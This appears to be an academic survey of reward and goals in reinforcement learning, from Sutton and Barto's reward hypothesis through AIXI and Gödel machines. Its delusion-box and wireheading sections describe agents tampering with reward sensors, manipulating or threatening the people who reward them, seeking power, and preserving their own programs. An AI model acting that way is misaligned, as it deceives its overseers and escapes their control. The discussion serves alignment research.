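Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to its environment, as do a person's muscles. Sutton and Barto also place the device that calculates the reward outside the agent, even if it sits inside the robot's casing, because the reward defines the task. A delivery robot that could set its own reward could give itself the maximum even for delivering a damaged parcel.

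In Sutton and Barto's model, the boundary between agent and environment limits what the agent controls, but the agent may still know exactly how its reward depends on its actions. Even then it may find the problem hard, much as someone can understand how a Rubik's cube turns and be unable to solve it. The agent could learn everything about its environment without changing what earns it reward. This follows from Sutton and Barto's decision to define reward as outside the agent's control. A real robot might still be able to reach the device that produces its reward, a problem now known as reward tampering, which later writers on AIXI took up.

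They also advise designers to reward only the result they want, not the means of achieving it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even if it meant losing the game.

### The reward hypothesis

According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton made a much bolder claim in 2004, known as the reward hypothesis. It holds that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In 1998, the computer scientist John McCarthy had defined intelligence as the computational part of being able to achieve goals in the world. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) note that if both the hypothesis and this definition are right, solving reinforcement learning would also solve AI. They add that the reverse might hold too, since a system that could achieve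 every kind of goal would have to maximise reward at least implicitly.

If the hypothesis is true, a designer can combine any goal with any environment by choosing the rewards. But if some goals have no matching reward, this model cannot represent an agent that has them, even if such an agent could exist.

### A goal with no matching reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the reward hypothesis by separating what a designer, Alice, wants from the reward she uses to convey it to a learner, Bob. They allowed only Markov rewards, which depend on the latest step alone. Alice's goal could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They proved that each kind of goal includes some that no Markov reward can express.

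One of their examples has two states and two actions. It could describe a robot that goes back and forth between two neighbours who share a thin wall, and either rings or knocks at each door. Alice wants it to ring at one door and knock at the other, so that the neighbours can tell whose parcel has come, but she doesn't mind which door gets which. Let a and b be the rewards for ringing and knocking at the first door, and c and d the rewards for ringing and knocking at the second. Without discounting, the four policies earn these totals on each round:

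| First door | Second door | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Knock | Yes | a + d |
| Knock | Ring | Yes | b + c |
| Ring | Ring | No | a + c |
| Knock | Knock | No | b + d |

The two acceptable policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Alice therefore can't choose rewards that make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones. Discounting changes the weight of the reward at the second door, but the two totals are still equal.

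Goals like this are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the proportion without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Alice can solve this problem if the robot's state records what it did at the last door, because she can then reward it for doing the opposite. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel's group later fixed the example with a similar addition to the state.

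Another result is harder to reconcile with the independence of goals and facts. Abel and colleagues proved that even when a goal has a matching reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. Alice would then need to know where Bob will work before she could tell him what she wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, discuss a natural goal that raises this difficulty, that of always being able to return to the start. In a building she knows, Alice can penalise entering any room with no way back, but those penalties will be wrong for a building with different doors.

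Skalse and Abate also point out that the hypothesis is easy to satisfy if a goal is just one policy with a fixed action for each state. A designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's reward of 1 for whatever a person does, this is of little use, because the designer must already know what the agent should do. Skalse and Abate instead ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly, since an agent in a complicated environment will rarely find the best policy.

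### Five axioms for reward

If a goal is a set of policies, an agent needs no intelligence to achieve it beyond following one of them. Bowling and colleagues raise this objection to Abel's approach and start from preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories. The preferences make no reference to the environment, which only determines how likely each policy makes each history. Bowling and colleagues proved that such preferences have a matching Markov reward exactly when they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern:

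- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
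- **Temporal indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

Suppose a fair coin will decide whether a robot makes a dry delivery or a soaked one, and the robot will have to wait at a red light before one of the two. If the factor for waiting is 1, the fifth axiom requires the robot not to care which delivery comes after the light. Let the dry delivery be worth 10, the soaked one 0 and the wait −1. The gamble is worth ½ × 9 + ½ × 0 = 4.5 if the light comes before the dry delivery, and ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1) = 4.5 if it comes before the soaked one. If the factor is below 1, whatever comes after the wait counts for less, so the axiom uses a biased coin to compensate.

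Alice's wish about the neighbours breaks this axiom. The factor is never negative, so it can shrink the gap between two continuations but can't reverse which one is preferred. But Alice prefers that the robot knock at the second door if it rang at the first, and ring if it knocked.

In the theorem, t·h stands for the history in which step t comes before history h. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that ranks lotteries by its expected value and has the form

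u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for step t alone and the empty history has a utility of 0. The discount factor γ(t) may differ from one step to another.

The first four axioms already yield a reward of a more general kind. They guarantee a utility for every history, so a designer can make the reward for each step equal to the utility it adds:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

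These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. For example, if ringing and then knocking has a utility of 1, while ringing alone or ringing and then doing anything else has a utility of 0, the robot earns a reward of 1 for knocking after it has rung. The reward hypothesis is therefore trivially true of any goal that satisfies the first four axioms, provided that something can track the whole history. Bowling and colleagues warn that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to do this. The fifth axiom identifies the goals that don't require this memory.

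### Goals that break the other axioms

More memory doesn't help if a goal breaks one of the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues consider agents that maximise one total while keeping the expected value of another at or above a limit. Suppose a robot's fast route scores 1 for speed and −1 for quietness, while its slow route scores 0 for speed and 1 for quietness. Its owner wants as much speed as possible without letting average quietness fall below 0. Taking the fast route every day would break the limit, so the owner prefers that the robot choose its route each day by tossing a coin, which gives averages of 0.5 for speed and 0 for quietness.

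Roadworks then force the robot onto the slow route on half of all days. If it takes the fast route on the remaining days, it averages 0.5 for speed and stays within the limit. If it tosses a coin on those days, it averages only 0.25. The owner now prefers taking the fast route to tossing a coin, which violates Independence.

No single reward reproduces this goal. If each point of quietness earns w, the fast route earns 1 − w and the slow route earns w. The robot will always take the fast route if w is below 0.5 and the slow one if w is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 it has no preference, so it could break the limit.

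Bowling and colleagues conclude that such objectives do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes. But the owner's wish is ordinary, so one could just as well conclude that the reward hypothesis is false. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a related argument about living things. A drive sets a minimum level to reach, and minimum levels can violate Independence and Continuity as the noise limit does. Having several drives is not in itself a problem, because a fixed formula could combine them into one number.

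*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops Continuity so that an agent can treat one outcome as infinitely bad. The agent first minimises the probability of that outcome, and considers other rewards only when options are equally safe. A single number can't express this, because even with a penalty of a million, an agent would accept a one-in-two-million chance of disaster for one extra unit of reward. The paper shows that two numbers, compared in a fixed order, are enough. In practice, two options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so an agent that followed this rule strictly would almost never use the second number.

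Extra rewards can also replace memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards can pick it out. For the neighbours, Alice could use one reward to count rings and another to count knocks, and require a minimum of each.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan question Completeness as well. Someone may be unable to rank happiness against justice, or a walk on the beach against breakfast. This differs from finding the two equally good, because adding a small bonus to one option would break a tie but might not make the options comparable. Anyone who writes a reward function has to make such comparisons anyway. The three also note that Independence rules out the choices many people make in Allais's lotteries. They recommend that researchers learn what the axioms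 demand and consider other ways of describing goals.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares eleven of these notations and rates eight as able to express goals that Markov reward cannot. One of the eight is temporal logic, whose formulas can describe a whole course of events. Abel and Ho treat reward as the notation for a goal and the ranking of policies it produces as the goal's meaning, so different rewards can express the same goal. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might reward herself whenever she runs faster than the day before. Unless she also penalises getting slower, she has changed her goal, because she can earn endless reward by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up.

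These alternatives still let a designer specify the goal separately from the facts about the environment. The limits apply to reward as one way to write down goals, and none of these proofs shows that knowing more would force an agent to give up a goal.

### The designer's reward and the agent's

Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective if it belongs to the agent, which can then calculate the reward from its own observations. They call a goal objective if it belongs to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does. For example, a delivery robot's owner might get feedback from customers that the robot never receives. The theorem still applies to the histories the designer observes, and the designer sends the agent rewards it could not have calculated itself. Daniel Dewey had already objected in 2011 that an agent built to maximise reward would pursue the reward itself rather than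 what the designer meant it to represent.

The designer in this account gives the agent her own measure of success as its reward. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed that an agent can do better by that measure when it learns from a different reward. They were thinking of animals, whose reward signals all come from inside their own bodies. Evolution favours reproductive success, but animals also find play and exploration rewarding. Singh and colleagues therefore distinguished a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole history, from the reward function it learns from. They defined the best reward function as the one that leads a given learner to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments.

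In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from one lifetime to the next. The agent gained a point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions on agents that used Q-learning. The best one differed from the fitness function:

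| Agent's condition | Fitness per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one penalised hungry agents for being thirsty. The ideal penalty was 0.04, the gap between the first two rows. Under some of the other reward functions, agents spent so much time avoiding thirst that they ate too little.

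In the second experiment, the food was inside boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box rewarding in itself. Agents with that reward practised opening the empty boxes and were ready when food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

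Drinking and opening boxes are only means to fitness, but the best reward functions made them final goals for the agent. This seems to conflict with Sutton and Barto's advice about chess, but that advice guards against an agent that pursues the means at the expense of the end, as the agents that drank too much did. Singh and colleagues, including Barto, avoided this by testing thousands of reward functions against the fitness function. A designer can do the same only if she can measure what she wants and run that many trials.

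Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, traced the benefit to the agent's limits. They simulated a bird that hunts for worms in three corridors and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird's own reward could also include a bonus for actions it had not tried recently. The bonus helped most at intermediate planning depths, when the bird often could not plan far enough ahead to reach the worm. It made no difference to a bird that did not plan at all, or to one that could plan at least eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere.

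In another version, the bird could plan ahead without limit, but it couldn't see a worm until it reached one and had no memory of where it had looked. With the designer's own measure as its reward, it ate about 9 worms in a million steps, compared with 6,000 if it had moved at random. With a reward that gave most of the weight to trying neglected actions, it ate about 74,500. A bird that kept track of where it had looked ate about 115,300 without any bonus for trying neglected actions. The best final goal to give an agent can therefore depend on what the agent can see, remember and work out, even when the designer wants the same thing.

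## AIXI and its external reward channel, from 2000

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an agent that, unlike Singh's and Sorg's, has unlimited memory and computing power. He called it AIXI, joining "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the agent's beliefs. Hutter (2003) explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that designers usually know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance. AIXI starts without knowing how the world works or what will earn it reward, and learns both from experience.

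### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI and its environment take turns for a fixed number of cycles, m. Each choice involves four steps.

1. AIXI receives a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward.
2. It considers every computer program that could be its environment, meaning every program that takes AIXI's actions as input and produces percepts as output. A program ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight.
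3. It drops every program whose output differs from the percepts so far.
4. For each policy, it works out how much reward each remaining program would pay from now until cycle m. It adds up these totals, multiplied by the weights, and takes the first action of the policy with the highest sum.

If R(q, π) is the future reward that program q would pay an agent following policy π, AIXI maximises

V(π) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × R(q, π)

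with the sum running over all the programs that fit the history. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) traces the third step to Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, and the weights to William of Ockham, who preferred simple explanations. Ray Solomonoff had combined the two ideas in a theory of prediction in the 1960s, and researchers call the resulting weights the universal prior.

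Two short programs are enough to show the method, although real environments would need very long ones. Suppose AIXI controls a delivery robot that can leave each parcel in the porch or with a neighbour, and only two programs fit its history. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, or two thirds and one third of the total.

| Program | Weight | Share | Reward for porch | Reward for neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
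| 2 bits | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1 |

With one delivery left, the porch is worth 0.5 and the neighbour 1/3, so AIXI uses the porch. With ten left, always using the porch is worth 5. Trying the neighbour first earns nothing for the first parcel and 4.5 for the other nine if the 2-bit program is right, and 10 in total if the 3-bit program is right. The weighted average is 2/3 × 4.5 + 1/3 × 10, or about 6.3, so AIXI tries the neighbour. If the reward is 0, it drops the 3-bit program and uses the porch from then on.

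AIXI explores without the bonus that Sorg's bird needed, because its plans account for how it will use what it learns. It explores only when it expects the information to increase its reward. With one delivery left, it would never learn how much reward the neighbour option gives. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. Independent formation therefore fails for AIXI, because its pursuit of reward determines what it learns.

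### Why the reward goes only one way

Before Hutter introduces reward, his agent and environment are symmetrical. Each is a machine that reads the other's output and replies. Hutter deliberately breaks this symmetry by splitting the percept into an observation and a reward. He expected that humans would eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and wrote that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Only the agent has to learn, though the people can learn from its actions if they like. Hutter added that this arrangement does not stop the agent from becoming more intelligent than the people who reward it.

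### An agent that no computer can run

AIXI has to know which programs fit its history, but some programs run forever without producing their next percept, and no general method can identify them all. A computer could therefore only produce a series of estimates that eventually settle, and could never confirm that they had settled. Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. Its computing time is proportional to t × 2^l, so a limit of 100 bits multiplies t by about 10^30. A much cruder approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, still regard AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence, but say that practical algorithms that scale are hard to find.

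AIXI also led to a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions by psychologists and others and condensed them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is a computable environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.

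Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 2 and 3 bits. A specialist that earned 1 in the second and nothing in the first would score 1/8, or 0.125. A generalist that earned 0.4 in both would score 0.4 × (1/4 + 1/8) = 0.15. For the same reason, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it earns almost nothing outside chess. AIXI has the highest possible score, since its formula maximises the same kind of sum. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable either.

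Program lengths depend on the programming language, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of language "highly nontrivial", and even the small delivery example supports this. If another language swapped the lengths of the two delivery programs, the neighbour would be worth 2/3 instead of 1/3, and AIXI would use the neighbour even for its last parcel.

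More experience does not always correct a bad choice of language. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that some universal priors keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. For example, a language might need very few bits to encode a program that ends all reward forever once the robot visits the neighbour. If that program has enough weight, AIXI never visits the neighbour, so it never gets the evidence that would rule the program out. Making AIXI explore more than its formula recommends can reduce the problem. AIXI as Hutter defined it has an unlimited ability to learn from whatever it perceives, but that does not mean it will come to know everything.

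### One goal and many tasks

Unlike STRIPS, AIXI has no goal line for a user to change. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent, but thought this would limit each agent to a single goal. Explaining a goal in words would require the agent to understand language. They chose a reward signal instead, and accepted that "in a sense its goal is fixed", because the agent always tries to maximize its reward. They compared it to an animal that always wants treats but will learn whatever trick earns them.

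AIXI receives reward as part of its percept, so, like Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot, it has to learn what earns reward as a fact about its environment. Genewein and colleagues explain that every hypothesis AIXI considers describes both how the world might work and how it might give rewards. The two programs in the delivery example differ only in which delivery the robot's owner will reward. To give AIXI a different task, the owner has to change what she rewards, which changes the environment.

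Suppose two owners each have a robot controlled by AIXI, and one owner rewards dry parcels while the other rewards wet ones. The robots will soon behave in opposite ways because they have learned different things about their owners. Both have the same final goal, total reward, although they may look like agents with the same knowledge and opposite goals. If the owners swapped robots, each robot would gradually change its behaviour to suit its new owner, without any change in its final goal.

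AIXI therefore shows only that one particular final goal can go with an unlimited ability to learn, so Armstrong's use of AIXI to support the orthogonality thesis needs a version with a replaceable goal. If the reward hypothesis is true, an owner could express any goal through the rewards she gives, but AIXI would still pursue that goal only as a means to reward.

### The delusion box

AIXI would have no reason to do its task if it found a way to get the reward without doing it. One such way is reward tampering, which means interfering with whatever measures or delivers the reward. Researchers also call this wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special kind of reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, the measurement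 works as designed but fails to capture what the designer wanted. For example, if a moisture sensor determines a delivery robot's reward, the robot could hack the reward by delivering an empty dry box, or tamper with it by wrapping the sensor in plastic. A better sensor might prevent the hacking, but preventing the tampering requires keeping the robot away from the sensor.

According to *Delusion Box*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. In 2011, Ring and Orseau formalized a similar argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between the environment and the agent's senses. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but as part of each action the agent can program it to alter what the agent perceives.

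Let P be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects to earn without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, it can expect at least P per step. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, even on the generous assumption that a world without a box always pays the maximum. Using the box is better once

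P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest deliveries earn 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box once it is more than two thirds sure that it has one. If they earn 0.9, it must be about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be that confident.

The four agents in the comparison use the same decision rule and can start with the same beliefs. They differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

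| Agent | What has utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning (includes AIXI) | Reward received | Shows itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet its goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself the shortest such sequence |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out many possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

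The goal-seeking agent has its own utility function and receives no reward, but it still uses the box because its utility depends only on what it observes. Replacing reward with another goal is therefore not enough to prevent tampering.

Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not full proofs, but the case against AIXI is strong in any environment where some action reaches the reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) observes that in most studies of tampering, exploiting the reward channel is the best policy for the given reward, and the only uncertainty is whether the agent will discover it. It cites Africa and Ting, who saw agents inflate their grades when those grades set their reward. AIXI considers every program, including those with a route to the reward channel, so it is unlikely to miss a route that its experience points to.

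Hutter thought in 2012 that AIXI would probably not "take drugs" in this way, because doing so would kill it and lose it later reward, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. Their analysis gives a reason to doubt him, because a reinforcement-learning agent needs to fake only its reward, not its other percepts, and so can still detect danger. In a second model, where the environment can alter the agent's program, they describe conditions under which the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to preserve its own program. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because they can't detect threats if they fake their observations.

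Learning about the box changes AIXI's knowledge but not its final goal. With that knowledge, pursuing the goal no longer means doing what its owner wanted. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) concludes that nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks, because it would eventually take control of its reward. That conclusion would probably apply where people give the reward, since Hutter lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the things AIXI might do, but not to a game in which no move affects how the score is kept.

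### A goal that the agent cannot fake

Dewey responded to such problems in 2011 by replacing reward with uncertainty about which utility function is right. Others gave AIXI a single new utility function. The first was Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), who objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous because it needs a teacher to reward it. The knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher. Its utility function is

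u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total probability that the agent originally gave to the environments that fit history h. If four environments start with a probability of 1/4 each, an observation that rules out two of them lowers ρ from 1 to 1/2, which raises the agent's utility from −1 to −1/2.

The delusion box doesn't help an agent whose goal is to seek knowledge. Every hypothesis that includes the box already predicts what the agent has programmed it to show, so seeing that output rules none of them out. Orseau told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, since it already knows whatever it would put into the environment. He suspected but wasn't sure that knowledge-seeking was the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

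Random events are a problem for the first version. Each toss of a fair coin halves the probability of the history, so the agent could gain utility by watching coin tosses forever. *Satisfied, Not Solving* describes a similar weakness in an experiment where a curious agent could change the channel on a "noisy TV", which gave it internal reward that was useless for its task. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed a later version that does not count noise as information. They proved that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, which AIXI need not do.

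A knowledge-seeking agent has a different final goal from AIXI, so total reward is not the only goal that can be combined with universal learning. But its beliefs and goals are less separate than AIXI's, because its utility function u is built from its probability function ρ, and a designer who changed ρ would also change u. This connection makes the agent immune to the box, but the immunity doesn't extend to a robot that is supposed to care about parcels.

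### Utility computed from a world model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looked for a remedy that would work for more ordinary goals. When his dogs were out of sight, he still cared how they were, and judged from what he knew that they were resting in the kitchen. A film could fool his eyes without making him think that the dogs were any happier. He proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment from its history, and then compute utility from the state of the model:

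u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here q is the model that best explains the history h, and z is a possible history of the model's hidden states.

Suppose a dry parcel has a utility of 1 and a wet one 0. A robot that has carried its parcel through the arcade may be 90% sure that the parcel is dry, which gives an expected utility of 0.9. If the robot leaves the parcel in the rain and programs its camera to show a dry one, it learns nothing from the picture, because it knows that it chose the picture. If its model now gives a dry parcel a probability of 0.1, the expected utility is 0.1. The model has to take account of the robot's actions as well as its observations, or it would treat the fake picture as evidence that the parcel is dry.

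This solution makes the goal harder to write. The designer has to state it before the agent learns its model, so she can't say which part of the model represents the parcel. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as a person's name, address and photograph, to match to something in the model later. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He accepts that a designer who knows nothing about the environment can't define a model-based utility function. STRIPS goals were similarly limited to the model's vocabulary, but the programmer knew that vocabulary beforehand.

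In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard adds that the utility function has to depend on the whole history, because the agent's model does. If later evidence changes the model, the utility of past events can change too. The designer's specifications stay the same, but what they refer to depends on the agent's beliefs.

Hibbard supported the proposal with two examples but did not prove that it works in general. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed that basing utility on states does not guarantee that an agent avoids wireheading. If the utility of a state is the number on a reward display, then a state in which someone has jammed the display at 1 has the highest possible utility, even if the agent's model is perfectly accurate. To avoid this, the utility function has to depend on the part of the world the display is meant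 to measure and ignore the display itself. Hibbard replied that his utility functions were different in spirit. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he grants that they need an accurate model but points out that an agent with a bad model can fail in simpler ways, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, proposed defining utility as a function of the agent's actions and the program that runs the world, which together determine everything that happens. Such an agent could care about a parcel it will never see again. But its designer would need a way to find the parcel in any program that might be running the world, which is Hibbard's matching problem again.

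### When a hypothesis stops predicting

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter gave AIXI a general utility function over histories. They wanted a class of agents whose final goals a user could specify, partly because an agent that maximises reward might seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose. They required the utility function to be continuous, and they also had to deal with a gap in AIXI's beliefs that had been hidden when the agent maximised reward.

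Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture make predictions for a while and then stop. AIXI has to include them because no algorithm can filter them all out. As a result, after some histories the probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1. The original formula adds up rewards as they arrive, so it treats a history that stops as if it gives no further reward. A utility function defined only for endless histories assigns no value to a history that stops.

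Wyeth and Hutter discuss two interpretations of the missing probability. It could be the chance that the agent dies, in which case the designer has to assign utilities to histories that end. Or it could represent ignorance about what comes next, in which case the agent needs a rule for choosing without definite probabilities. They study a pessimistic rule that assumes the worst continuation.

In their example, a safe action always pays 1. A risky action pays 2, but each time the agent tries it, there is a probability of 1/2 that the predictions stop before the payment. Rewards in the first cycle count for a half, those in the second for a quarter, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth

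1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

Under the death interpretation, always taking the risky action is worth

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3

The agent should therefore assume the worst. Under the ignorance interpretation, rewards continue after the predictions stop, and the worst possible continuation gives 1 per cycle, the lowest reward in the example. The predictions stop before any reward with probability 1/2, which makes the total 1, and after one reward with probability 1/4, which makes it 1.5. Weighting the total in every case by its probability and adding them up gives 4/3.

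| Interpretation of the missing probability | Safe | Risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |

The two rows have the same programs, weights and rewards but lead to different choices. Neither the agent's observations nor its ranking of endless histories shows which row is right. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would give zero reward, and the two interpretations would give the same result.

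Under the death interpretation, the zero point of the reward scale also matters. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes the safe action worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent now prefers to risk death. Such a shift usually changes no choice, but it does here because death stays at 0. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter on how agents with negative rewards can behave suicidally. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, but they say that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

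Once a designer has settled this question, the new version has the replaceable goal that AIXI lacked. Two agents can start with the same universal prior, one with a utility function that favours dry parcels and the other with one that favours wet parcels. World knowledge can then be freely combined with any continuous utility function over histories. If that function depends only on observations, as the goal-seeking agent's does, the agent will still use a delusion box.

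### The wall between the agent and the world

Hutter's model represents the agent and the environment as two machines, each with a work tape that the other can't read or write. They exchange only actions and percepts. The environment can give AIXI misleading percepts or withhold reward, but it can't interfere with AIXI's calculations or change what AIXI maximises. The stability of AIXI's final goal is therefore an assumption of the model, not a result. The reward is less protected, because the environment produces it and AIXI's actions can influence it.

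Ring and Orseau call the assumption that agents exist outside their environment strong and unrealistic. A real delivery robot carries its computer with it, so a flood, a thief or the robot's own arm could reach the part that stores its goal. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI can't represent itself as part of its environment. All of its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them can contain AIXI itself or a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about, along with other agents like them.

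## Self-modifying agents that keep their utility function, from 2003

AIXI cannot change its own goal, because in Hutter's model its actions cannot alter its program. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines* (2003), described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its goal. Whether it keeps the goal depends on how it chooses its rewrites.

### The Gödel machine

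A Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe:

- the hardware, and how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the machine's starting program, including the proof searcher
- whatever the programmer knows about the environment, which may be only a set of possible probability distributions
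- the rewards for certain inputs, and the costs of actions and computing time
- the utility function u.

A program can contain instructions for printing itself, so the machine can include a description of its own code without circularity. The programmer can choose any utility function that can be stated formally, such as expected total reward or worst-case performance, so the design allows goals and world knowledge to be combined freely.

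The searcher tries out programs that write proofs until one of them proves a theorem of this form:

u(make this rewrite now) > u(keep running the present program)

The machine then makes the rewrite. Keeping the present program includes letting it search further, so the utility of keeping it already accounts for any better rewrite the search might find later. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost directly from this. It states that if the axioms are consistent, making the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for an alternative.

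Suppose a delivery robot has 100 deliveries left and scores 7 on each. It finds a rewrite that would raise the score to 8 but delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would need another 60 deliveries to find a rewrite that scores 9, waiting would score 60 × 7 + 40 × 9 = 780 in total. Rewriting now would score 800, so the robot rewrites now. If the searcher would need only 20 deliveries, waiting would score 20 × 7 + 80 × 9 = 860, so the robot keeps searching. It doesn't have to calculate these totals, as long as it can prove which is higher.

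The theorem's guarantee depends on the axioms being accurate. A robot whose axioms misdescribe the weather could prove that a harmful rewrite was useful. The machine must also forgo every improvement that it cannot prove useful, and Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent axioms rich enough for arithmetic leave some truths unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that for some environments and utility functions the machine would never prove any rewrite useful. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) derives another impossibility result, using programs whose behaviour depends on their own code.

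Rewrites of the goal have to pass the same test. Suppose the robot wants dry parcels and considers a rewrite that would make it want wet ones. The u in the theorem is its present utility function, which gives soaked parcels a low score, so if its axioms are accurate, the robot will find no proof in favour of the rewrite. It could still adopt a utility function that is quicker to calculate and leads to the same deliveries. Later rewrites would then have to satisfy the new function, but the robot has to consider their effects when it judges the first one.

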